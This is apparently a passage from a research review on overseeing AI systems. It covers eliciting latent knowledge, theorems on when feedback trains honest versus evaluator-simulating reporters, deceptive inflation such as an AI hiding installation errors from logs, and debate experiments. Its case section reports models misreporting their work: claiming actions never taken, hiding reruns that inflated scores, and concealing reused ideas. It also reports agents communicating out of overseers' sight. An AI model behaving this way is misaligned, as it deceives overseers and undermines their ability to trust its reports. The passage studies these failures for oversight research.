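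"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" keeps the problem manageable by limiting it to questions with a clear answer. Suppose someone asks an AI whether the chair in the room at 7:06 is the one that was there a minute earlier. The AI may represent the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting object that corresponds to a chair. But if someone had swapped the chair for a lookalike at 7:05, the answer "yes, nothing has happened to it" would still be clearly wrong. The correct answer depends on whether the chair looks the same because it was left alone or because a lookalike replaced it, and an AI that predicts the room accurately has probably distinguished the two, whatever concepts it uses.

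### Penalties for imitating people

Because the two reporters can give the same answers in training, Christiano and colleagues also looked for ways to penalize the human simulator for how it works. It has to contain a model of how people reason, while the honest reporter needs only a kind of dictionary. Penalizing size might therefore favour the honest reporter, unless its dictionary becomes very large.

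In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die by three simple rules. Suppose people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and recognize an object by its size and movement. An honest reporter must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. For an object of a million cells, this could take a million entries, while the people's own description, "moves diagonally", is short.

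A penalty for computing time has a similar problem. Suppose simulating a person takes 10,000 steps, and the honest reporter has to look at 1% of the predictor's variables, one per step. With 100,000 variables, the honest reporter takes 1,000 steps, fewer than the simulation, but with ten million it takes 100,000, which is more. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this penalty, because training could include cases in which it is hard to work out what a person should conclude, and the honest reporter could reuse work that the predictor has already done. Such cases are hard to find. Decrypting a message is hard, for example, but both reporters could fail at it.

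*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers rewarding a reporter for relying on calculations that the predictor makes early. The predictor may work out that a thief takes the diamond long before it works out the final video, and the human simulator has to wait for the video. But this reward can favor the human simulator if a thief first makes the camera show a safe diamond indefinitely, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is complete, a reporter can tell what people will believe before the predictor has settled whether the theft takes place.

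Answers could also be checked against each other. Suppose the predictor has learned that a certain pattern of memory use brings a 49% chance of tampering, while people think the chance is 1%. The vault's defences have an independent 1% chance of stopping the thief. Either event makes the diamond look safe, so it looks safe about half the time. People who see a video of the diamond looking safe consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely. Over many cases, the human simulator therefore reports each about 25% of the time and almost never both, although independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The honest reporter gives 49% for tampering, 1% for a successful defence and about 0.5% for both, as expected of independent events.

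An overseer could notice this pattern without knowing which answers were false. But a more elaborate bad reporter could adjust its answers to remove the pattern. To do this, it would need information about the direction in which people are wrong, and a model only slightly better than theirs might provide that.

Christiano and colleagues compare such checks to proofs in which two provers cannot communicate and must give consistent answers whatever the verifier asks. A verifier can check a much broader class of problems this way than with one prover or two competing provers. They did not find a check that reliably makes honesty the easiest strategy for a reporter, nor did they show that none exists. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

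If they had to use such an AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. If each of five reporters independently had an even chance of being honest, the chance that none was honest would be only 3%. But reporters that learn from the same people's labels could all fail together.

### Honest answers and true answers

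Friedl and colleagues formalized the problem using causal influence diagrams. The arrows into the AI's answer show what it observes, as in the drone example, and those into its reward show what the developers use to score it. In one example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but nobody has recorded it, so it is a latent variable for both the AI and the developers. The developers can reward a correct answer about the temperature, but they cannot make the reward depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

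An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the AI's best guess. If $o$ is what the AI observes and $\Pr_A$ stands for probability in the AI's own model of the world, then the answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest when

$$\Pr_A(Y=y \mid o) \ge \Pr_A(Y=y' \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } y'.$$

A football referee can make an honest call that is wrong, either from lack of information or from a bad model of the world. A referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes lack the information to make the right call. Another referee has linesmen who never make a mistake, but believes someone has bribed them and overrules them. This referee has all the information needed, and makes wrong calls because of a bad model of the world.

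Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, an AI's honest answers and the truthful answers are the same if the AI is capable enough to have learned a sufficiently accurate model and its observations leave only one possible answer. The second condition is hard to meet. It may hold for an AI that reads a contaminant level from a reliable instrument, but probably not for one that infers whether it is sunny from temperature and wind.

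Their definition of honesty also leaves out how confident the AI is, which an overseer may need to know. An AI that calls a drug batch "safe" is honest whether it thinks the batch is 51% or 99.9% likely to be safe, but a drug inspector would want the probability. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition because language models mostly state facts rather than probabilities.

### Two theorems about feedback

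Theorem 5.1, the first theorem about training, concerns evaluators whose mistakes the AI can learn to predict. Suppose the AI sees a sign that 90% of batches like this one are contaminated. The evaluator cannot see the sign and judges 80% of such batches safe. Answering "safe" then earns the reward 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the honest answer. An AI that gets the highest possible reward in training will therefore answer "safe". Friedl and colleagues call such an AI an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator might be a computer program instead of a person.

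Random mistakes do much less harm. If the evaluator knew the truth but randomly recorded the wrong verdict one time in ten, the honest answer, "contaminated", would earn the reward 82% of the time.

The theorem applies to every AI that answers optimally in training, so greater capability does not avoid the problem. But the theorem does not show that the AI will copy the evaluator in kinds of situations not included in training. A real AI may also fall short of the optimum and fail to learn a mistake that affects three labels in a thousand.

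If people know how an evaluator goes wrong, they may be able to tell the model during training. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with wrong sums, but labelled each example with how easily the evaluator would accept them. They then asked the model to answer for a stricter evaluator than any in training. It accepted 22% of wrong sums on average, compared with 48% after training without the labels, although in three of nine training runs the model kept its original habit of agreeing. The labels can only cover evaluator mistakes that someone has noticed.

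Theorem 5.2 instead assumes that the evaluator judges every training case correctly but would be wrong in some situation outside training. For example, a software engineer might correctly label every piece of code used in training but would miss an unusually subtle bug elsewhere. An AI that learned to say whether code is correct and one that learned to say what the engineer would think would both perform perfectly in training. If the training method does not favor one AI over another when they perform equally well in training, it may produce either one. The developers therefore cannot be certain of getting an honest AI, even with perfect feedback.

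The theorem formalizes the tie between the two reporters in the vault example and shows that the tie does not depend on the details of Bayes nets. It does not give the probability of getting the simulator, which could be one in a million or close to certainty, and the difference matters greatly in practice.

### What the theorems take for granted

Friedl and colleagues assume shared variables, which sets aside the mismatch of concepts that defeated imitative generalization. Without this assumption, it is harder to say what an honest answer is, so the result about honest and truthful answers coinciding may not hold. The negative result depends less on the assumption. If developers cannot be certain of honesty when everybody shares the same concepts, they are unlikely to find it easier when concepts differ.

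They also assume that each party makes the best possible use of its model of the world, so computing time is never a limit. Under that assumption, an AI given a public key and a message encrypted with it would always know the original message. A real AI could have an accurate model and a ciphertext that fits only one message, and still have to guess. Its honest answer would usually be false because it lacked the computation to find the right one, a possibility that the theorem on honesty and truth excludes.

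The assumption fits their code example poorly. They represent the engineer's failure as a change in what the engineer can observe, with correctness visible in training and latent afterwards, even though the engineer can read every line of the code. If it is clear what the program should do, the engineer would find the bug given enough time, so the gap is computational by the computing-time test. The conclusion of Theorem 5.2 still holds, because its proof requires only that the evaluator be wrong somewhere, for whatever reason.

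Indifference is the theorem's most important condition. Friedl and colleagues define a training method as indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The condition therefore depends partly on the developers' ignorance. Real training favors some AIs over others. As Harris and colleagues note, neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, and honesty may be the simpler function in most cases that matter. If developers could establish this, the theorem would no longer apply, even if they didn't change their training. The Game of Life example is a reason not to assume that honesty is simpler.

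Developers could also choose between reporters deliberately, by inspecting their internal workings. Two reporters may give the same 1,000 answers even though one relies on a quantity that follows the diamond and the other on the predicted picture. Theorem 5.2 concerns training that rewards only answers and so cannot choose between them. Inspection could let developers reward the first and reject the second, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on using it for feedback. The theorem does not show that this would succeed, and several explanations may fit the same network equally well, as happened in the experiments with tiny XOR networks. Christiano and colleagues expected the same difficulty, because anyone interpreting a complicated network needs a rule for deciding which interpretation is right.

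### Which gap the vault contains

The overseer of the vault has the same video and list of actions as the predictor. A sequence of actions that tampers with the camera differs from one that does not, and the overseer can read both. The two-worlds argument about the drug batch therefore does not apply directly, because it requires the overseer's evidence to be the same whether or not the batch is contaminated. The vault's overseer lacks the predictor's knowledge of what the actions do.

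Some of that gap is computational. If developers kept the recordings that the predictor learned from, with unlimited time they could find every model that predicts those recordings equally well, including ones that contain the unknown memory effect. Imitative generalization tries to do this with realistic resources. If the developers deleted the recordings, the gap becomes partly informational, as with the inspector's tablets.

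Even complete recordings may not settle whether the diamond is there. They contain only what the camera showed, so two models might predict every frame equally well but disagree about whether a perfect fake is on the pedestal. More computation would not decide between them. Someone could settle the matter for this one diamond by opening the vault and testing the stone, but nobody can inspect the results of a plan that the AI has only proposed, and inspecting them afterward is too late if the damage is irreversible.

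As with the drug manufacturer's AI, an overseer who has the weights can reproduce every calculation the AI performs. To determine what the AI takes to be true, the overseer also has to specify what would make one of those calculations a belief about the diamond.

If an AI had its own sensor in the vault and nobody saved the readings, the AI's internal state might be the only remaining trace of what the sensor showed. An overseer who could read that state would learn a fact about the vault that no amount of reasoning about the video could supply.

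## Feedback and reports when people see only part of what happened

A chat assistant may read twenty web pages before it answers a question. The user who rates the answer has usually read none of them, and the developers may train the next model on that rating. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what an AI learns from ratings like these.

In their model, the AI sees everything relevant that happens, and each complete history $s$ has a true value $G(s)$ to the human. She sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which histories could have produced it. If $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability she gives to the history $s'$ after seeing $o$, the apparent value of a history is

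$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

When the human compares two histories, she is more likely to prefer the one with the higher apparent value, with a probability given by the same kind of formula that turns reward-model scores into preferences. The standard training method doesn't account for her having seen only part of each history, so with enough comparisons it learns the apparent values (up to a constant) and trains the AI to maximize their average. The AI's reward then depends on what the human would believe, which is also the basis on which the human simulator answers questions.

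### An AI that hides its errors

Lang and colleagues' main example is an AI that installs software for a user who sees only the log. It first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point to her. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points, and failure subtracts 5. The AI can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log, so that the log shows a successful installation but not a failed one. In the paper's experiments, a hidden failure subtracts one point more than a visible one.

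If the log mentions only the drivers, the AI either stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. A user who considers these equally likely values the log at −2. A log that shows the failure is worth −4, so the AI gets a better rating by hiding it.

The table gives the average values of the three main options in two situations. "Suspicion" is the probability the user assigns to a hidden failure when only the drivers appear in the log.

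| What the AI does | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with an open log | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If the AI has a 50% chance of success, an open attempt would be best for the user, but training favours hiding errors. If the chance is 10%, stopping would be best for her, but training favours an open attempt that will probably fail, because stopping looks too much like a hidden failure.

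### Two ways to go wrong

Lang and colleagues measure how far the user's impression is off in each direction. The overestimation and underestimation errors of a history are

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)).$$

A policy is a rule for what the AI does in each situation. Each policy has average errors $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$, an average true value $J$ and an average apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if its $\bar{E}^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher. It shows overjustification if its $\bar{E}^-$ and $J$ are both lower.

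Hiding errors is deceptive inflation. A hidden failure worth −5 looks like −2, and this happens half the time, so $\bar{E}^+$ is 1.5, versus 0 for an open attempt. The pointless attempt in the second situation is overjustification, because it corrects the user's impression but loses more than the correction is worth. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

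Their Theorem 4.5 applies when each history always produces the same observation. Take a policy that is truly the best but that training would not choose, and one that training would choose but that is not truly the best. The second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the first. The reason is short. For every policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-.$$

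The policy that training chooses has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, which makes the left side larger. The right side must then be larger too, so $\bar{E}^+$ is higher or $\bar{E}^-$ is lower.

The theorem does not limit the user's loss, which is 0.5 in the first situation and 3.5 in the second. It also doesn't depend on what the AI intends, and its labels don't always match the ordinary meanings of the words. In another of the paper's examples, an AI installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a mathematics library. By default, a successful NumPy installation adds nothing to the log. A user who is 90% sure that a log with no NumPy entry means success gives the AI most of the credit for NumPy whether or not it tries to install it, so training favours skipping the installation. The definitions classify this as both overjustification and deceptive inflation,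 even though the AI hasn't tried to justify anything.

### How suspicious a user should be

In the CUDA example, making the user more suspicious removes the AI's incentive to hide errors only once her suspicion exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. Above that threshold, a log that mentions only the drivers looks worse to her than an open failure. A user who thought that three quarters of such logs concealed a failure would still train the AI to conceal failures.

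When CUDA has less than a one in three chance of installing, the AI should stop after installing the drivers, but training doesn't lead to that policy, however suspicious the overseers are. An AI that hides its errors produces either a visible success or the same log as an AI that stopped. Hiding errors therefore always looks at least as good as stopping, and sometimes better.

Suspicion also causes problems. If the user in the NumPy example thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, training favours a verbose log, which she would rather not read, because it proves that the AI did the work.

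The problem disappears if the user knows exactly what policy the AI follows and reasons perfectly. She would then treat a missing message as a failure whenever it meant failure under that policy, and apparent and true values would agree on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Feedback would also add little in this case, since a person who already knows how the AI behaves could estimate the policy's value without looking at any logs.

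### Correcting for what the user believed

The developers could instead take the user's limited view into account when they interpret her ratings. Suppose they know her beliefs exactly. They could then look for true values that would have produced the ratings she gave. Lang and colleagues show that two sets of values $G$ and $\tilde{G}$ fit the same ratings exactly when

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c,$$

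where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ averages to zero under her beliefs after every possible observation. $G'$ must also be a total of rewards for the individual states in a history, as $G$ is. They call the set of all such $G'$ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the ratings determine the values apart from the constant, which doesn't affect what the AI should do.

Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, so developers can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the user's ratings. Suppose she considers them equally likely and both are worth 10. Her ratings would be the same if a success without suppression were worth 0 and a success with suppression were worth 20. An AI trained on those values would hide its errors, even though the developers had modelled the user's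 beliefs correctly.

The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. Only two histories look the same, the one in which the AI stops after installing Python and the one in which it then silently installs NumPy. We can calculate the value of Python alone from the ratings of other logs, which tell us how much a failed installation lowers the value and how much Python followed by a failure is worth. Suppose the user rates the ambiguous log 0.5 points above the value of Python alone and believes there is a 10% chance of a silent success. A silent success must then be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 points more than Python alone.

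Lang and colleagues tested this correction with a simulated user, in two versions of each example. Standard training did not find the best policy in any of the four tests, while the corrected method found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain in that test.

They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough mistake about the user's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the values. A small mistake in the values can still change what the AI does. In the NumPy example, a verbose success is worth 4 points more than Python alone. If the developers assumed that the user gives a silent success a 13% chance instead of 10%, they would value the silent success at 0.5/0.13, or about 3.8 points. Verbose logging would then look better, and the AI would go back to it.

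Correcting the ratings helps the developers learn what the user wants despite what she missed, but it does not give her any fact she lacked. To remove the ambiguity about CUDA, somebody would have to rate a few installations while seeing the full list of commands. Lang and colleagues mention mixing such expensive, complete evaluations with cheaper ones.

### When the evidence is in plain view

Because people do not form beliefs about every possible history of a computer, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a belief as a list of features that a person thinks are present, each with a strength. They cite a 2017 simulation in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developers knew what the evaluators believed they saw,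 they could credit the approval to grasping rather than to what the hand actually did.

Lang and Forré separate two obstacles that the original model combined. The human may not have access to everything that happened, or she may see all of it but be unable to judge it, as with an attempted proof of a hard conjecture. The robot hand is an example of the first, because a second camera would have shown what happened. By the computing-time test, most examples of the second are computational asymmetries.

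Their main example is computational. Suppose a reviewer gives 1 point to a program that works and takes off 4 if she notices a security hole. One program in the training set has a hole that she misses, so she rates it 1. If she notices no holes in any other program, her ratings contain no information about how she feels about holes, and the developers might infer that she likes them. If the training set also includes a program with a hole that she does notice, which she rates −3, the developers can work out that she takes off 4 points for a hole and correct the other program's score from 1 to −3.

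In general, the ambiguity disappears if each possible history's features are a weighted sum of the feature lists the human believed she saw. She can be wrong about many individual cases as long as her beliefs cover enough combinations.

To correct the first program's score, however, the developers need to know that the program has a hole. Lang and Forré's theory assumes that the developers know which features each history really has, as well as what the human believes. For practical use, Lang and Forré tentatively suggest taking both from the internal representations of large AI models. The models need not represent the human's features in her own terms, as long as one fixed linear translation recovers both the actual features and the ones she believes are present. If the AI has not represented the hole in a form that such a translation can recover, the correction fails for this program.

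The same equations cover a hidden robot hand and a visible but unnoticed bug, because they represent only that a person's belief differs from the facts. The two problems need different remedies. A second camera could reveal the hand, but it wouldn't help a reviewer notice the bug, since she can already see the whole program.

### Hiding information for the user's benefit

An AI that shares the user's aims has no reason to improve its ratings at her expense. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that it may still hide things from her. In these games, the AI and the human receive the same payoff, but only the human knows her preferences, and each may observe things the other does not.

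Sharing a payoff often does make the AI more open. In one of their examples, the AI tries to install CUDA on a computer where logging is off, with a 50% chance of success. The user can then run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA works and loses 2 if it does not. Without a log, she would lose 0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. With a log, she runs it only if the installation succeeded, and gains 0.5 on average. Because the AI shares her payoff, it turns logging on.

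Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if it gives the human a less informative view than another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate payoff. One view is less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing the facts, for instance by deleting lines from a list.

Suppose a user asks for a list of CUDA versions. Six are available, and two of them will work with her other software. The AI knows which two, but it can communicate only by removing entries. If it leaves the list alone, she has a one in three chance of choosing a version that works. If it removes the four that don't work, she is certain to choose one that does, even if she doesn't know that anything is missing.

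Each removal, taken alone, interferes with the user's view, but the AI's policy as a whole may not. A user who knows that the AI removes exactly the versions that won't work learns from the shorter list which ones will. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies for the user and the AI in which the AI's policy as a whole does not interfere. They also prove that the AI never needs to remove anything if it knows nothing the user doesn't, or if it can tell her what it knows.

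An AI may also interfere to find out what the user wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers that are both built for ordinary processing. The AI disguises one as a graphics machine to see which kind she prefers, so that it can choose well for her later. It would not need this trick if she could tell it her preferences.

Interference can also make a decision easier. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, which the user then expects to be worth 4 on average. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of human error, in which people choose the better option more reliably when the difference in value is larger. At one level of reliability, the user gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. With the manual,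 she makes more mistakes when the difference is only 1, and she loses about twice as much from them as she gains from choosing more reliably when the difference is 7.

An overseer who finds that an AI has removed lines from a list therefore cannot conclude from this alone that the AI has bad aims. But if the AI could easily have added a note saying "these four will not work", it had much less reason to remove them. Emmons and colleagues caution, however, that messages take time to read and that the user may not understand them.

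### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Real reports often raise several questions, and the two tests can give a different answer for each. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often described actions it had not taken, such as running code on a laptop when it had no tool for running code. Suppose such a model says it ran a program to confirm that a number is prime. Anyone with enough computing time can check whether the number is prime, so that gap is computational. Whether the model ran the program is an informational question, which an overseer could answer with a list of the model's tools or a record of its actions.

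*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more complicated case, in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training language models. The benchmark was a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement and Fable 5 achieved none, but both wrote reports that implied success.

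The two models had repeated nearly identical training runs, and chance variation among the runs made their methods look better. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. The transcripts showed that both models had recognized the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

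A reader with the code, the data and enough computing power could find out whether either method works by running it many times, so that gap is computational. New runs would not reveal how many times the AI had tried before it wrote its report, so that gap is informational. The transcript closed it by showing the earlier attempts.

Both reports also made old ideas look new. An overseer with enough time could search for whether a method had already been published, but would need information about the AI's work to know where it got the idea. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the benchmark paper in training and based its method on a partial reconstruction of the paper's method. It did not mention this in its report, but Owen and Bye could see that it had searched the starting code for the method's name.

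OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. Such a report could supply the missing fact about repeated runs. Developers can check a confession in training only if they can find out some other way what the model did. For shortcuts they cannot detect, they have to hope the habit of confessing carries over.

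A dispute in biology was also about whether a finding was new. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents searching DNA databases had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, thought it was essentially the same as an unpublished finding that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

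For outside readers, this gap is informational. They could not find an unpublished result by searching every published paper, but the team's records could show what it had found and when. To learn whether that work influenced the agents, readers would also need to know what the agents had access to and how people guided the search. However, the dispute does not establish that the AI knew anything its overseers did not, because the Copenhagen researchers and Anthropic may together have had all the missing facts.

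An error in a mathematical proof is easier to classify. Retraction Watch reported that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and that it withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Everything needed to find such an error is on the page, so a reader who missed it lacked time or skill. Nobody needed a transcript of how the model wrote the proof to confirm the mistake, though one might have helped explain it.

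Overseers may not see what several AIs do together. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. An overseer who read only the agents' final answers could easily have missed this.

### How common such failures are

These cases show that capable AI systems sometimes give misleading accounts of their own work and that records of the work can expose those accounts, but not how often this happens. Investigators find a false report only if some record contradicts it, so collections of known cases omit failures that left no record. Accurate reports are missing too, because few people publish articles about them.

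The cases also do not show that human feedback caused the behaviour. Lang and colleagues prove what ideal training on unlimited comparisons would favour, but real training is not ideal and is not based only on human ratings. Owen and Bye consider the repeated runs a likely case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. They could not tell how much the behaviour reflected intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

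Controlled experiments do give rates, but only for the tasks they use. Smyth and colleagues, for example, found a high rate of misleading reports in file reviews, but the rate might be very different for agents that book travel or run laboratory equipment.

An organization can estimate its own rate of misleading reports by checking a random sample against complete records. If it checks 50 reports and finds 3 misleading, its best estimate is 6%, and the true rate is probably between about 1% and 17%. With 500 checks and 30 misleading reports, the range narrows to about 4% to 8%. The estimate covers only failures that the records can reveal. If an agent can act without leaving a log entry, checking more reports against the same logs will not reveal those actions.

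## Debate experiments with judges who lack information or lack ability

An overseer with complete records still has to find the entry that shows a report is false, and an opponent in a debate has a reason to point it out. Researchers have tested whether debate helps judges who cannot see the facts, and whether it also helps judges who see everything but reason less well than the debaters.

Irving and colleagues ran an early test in 2018 with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize a digit from a few of its pixels. Two programs that could see the whole picture argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels, which they could not alter. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters picked the six. The judge lacked information, since no amount of computation could recover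 the other pixels from those six.

### Readers with ninety seconds

Many later experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked 194 online workers to choose between two answers after 90 seconds with the whole story. On some questions the workers also saw short passages that a writer had picked to support each answer, and on others they saw both the passages and a written argument for each answer. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the passages. Adding the arguments brought no further gain.

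A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

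The judges in both studies had access to the story, so by the computing-time test they lacked time rather than information. A well-chosen passage saves a hurried reader a search, but the arguments gave these judges little that they could not get by skimming.

### Stories the judge never sees

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same set but kept the story from the judge altogether. Nineteen people took part, including twelve members of a university debating team. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software confirmed were exact. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

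The experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for a single answer and the judge may question that expert. The consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. The debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average, or about 970 of its 27,700 characters.

Consultants revealed more of the story (5.8%), so the amount of evidence does not explain the difference. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal a key passage. Disclosure theory predicts that an opponent will help when an informed party can hide evidence but cannot forge it, as was the case here.

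Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. When GPT-4 was a consultant for the wrong answer, it fooled judges only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants in the same role.

A few months later, stronger AI debaters did produce a gain. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), each debater wrote sixteen versions of an argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive.

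| Help for the judge | AI judges right | Human judges right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

As the debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than at defending wrong ones. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

Consultancy is a weak baseline, however, because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with several kinds of consultancy, including double consultancy, in which the judge reads arguments from two independent consultants, one for each answer. On easier questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%,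 62.0% and 65.7%. Hearing both sides therefore accounted for nearly all of debate's gain over a single consultant on the easier questions and about three fifths of it on the harder ones, with rebuttal accounting for the rest.

### What a confirmed quotation confirms

The hidden-story experiments all depend on some way to confirm quotations. In Khan and colleagues' version, a program searches the story for the same string of words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks the quotation as verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't. The experimenters told the judges to trust only verified quotations. In a survey, 81% of the human judges said they relied mostly on quotations.

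This tool gives the judge a limited form of query access. The judge cannot choose which parts of the story to read, but either debater can use the tool to confirm that a sentence appears in it. Debaters therefore gain little by inventing sentences, and if one leaves out an unfavorable sentence, the opponent will probably quote it.

Khan and colleagues tested how much this matters by letting AI debaters use only quotations, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, judges did best with quotations alone, worse with both, and worst with arguments alone. Without quotations, an expert defending the wrong answer could lie more easily, and arguments helped the wrong side even when quotations were available.

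In these studies, the arguments-only condition comes closest to testing unverified evidence, but it removes the quotations as well as the checking. A direct test would let both debaters quote freely without marking which quotations were invented. Khan and colleagues expect that a dishonest debater would then make up a story in which the wrong answer is right, and that the judge could not detect this. The zero-sum argument about a debate with nothing to look up leads to the same expectation. The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' study also sometimes believed quotations that the tool had marked as unverified, so some judges may need more than a warning label.

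A verified quotation shows that the words are in the text. That is usually enough for a made-up story, because nothing outside the story can contradict it, though a verified line of dialogue may be a character's lie. It is not enough for a laboratory report, because if the AI wrote a false reading into the report, the tool would correctly verify a quotation of it.

Some answers are also harder to support with quotations than others, such as those that depend on something that never happens in the story or on a hint that no single sentence contains. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. In 67% of them, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

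The hidden-story studies are therefore good evidence about cases where the overseer lacks information but somebody can confirm the premises. They provide little evidence about an overseer who has only the AI's word for what happened.

### When the judge can see everything

Khan and colleagues had less success with questions where no text was hidden from the judge. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate beat direct answering on only one of ten question sets. Debate also did not help when a weaker model, Claude 2, judged GPT-4. This was one reason they chose to hide stories from the judge, which forces the judge to use the debate when they might otherwise ignore it and answer from their own knowledge.

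In 2024 Kenton and colleagues ran a broader comparison using nine tasks, 128 questions from each and about five million model calls. Three tasks withheld an article from the judge. The other six withheld nothing, and included mathematics, logic and questions about images. The debaters were all Gemini Pro 1.5, and four models of different strength acted as judges. The table compares debate with the judge answering directly. It omits the image task, where only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge and debate made no clear difference.

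| Judge | Article kept from the judge | Same material for all |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same as the debaters | Better | Worse |

The one improvement in the last column had a p-value of 0.037, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if debate made no difference. Judges also never did as well with debate as they did when given the article, so an overseer who can get the relevant information directly should use it.

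One pair of tasks comes close to separating the information gap from the ability gap. GPQA is a set of very difficult science questions, each with an expert's explanation of the answer. Kenton and colleagues ran it once with only the debaters seeing the explanation and once with nobody seeing it. But the explanation also made the debaters better informed, so if debate works better in the first version, the reason could be either that the judge lacks useful information or that the debaters know more.

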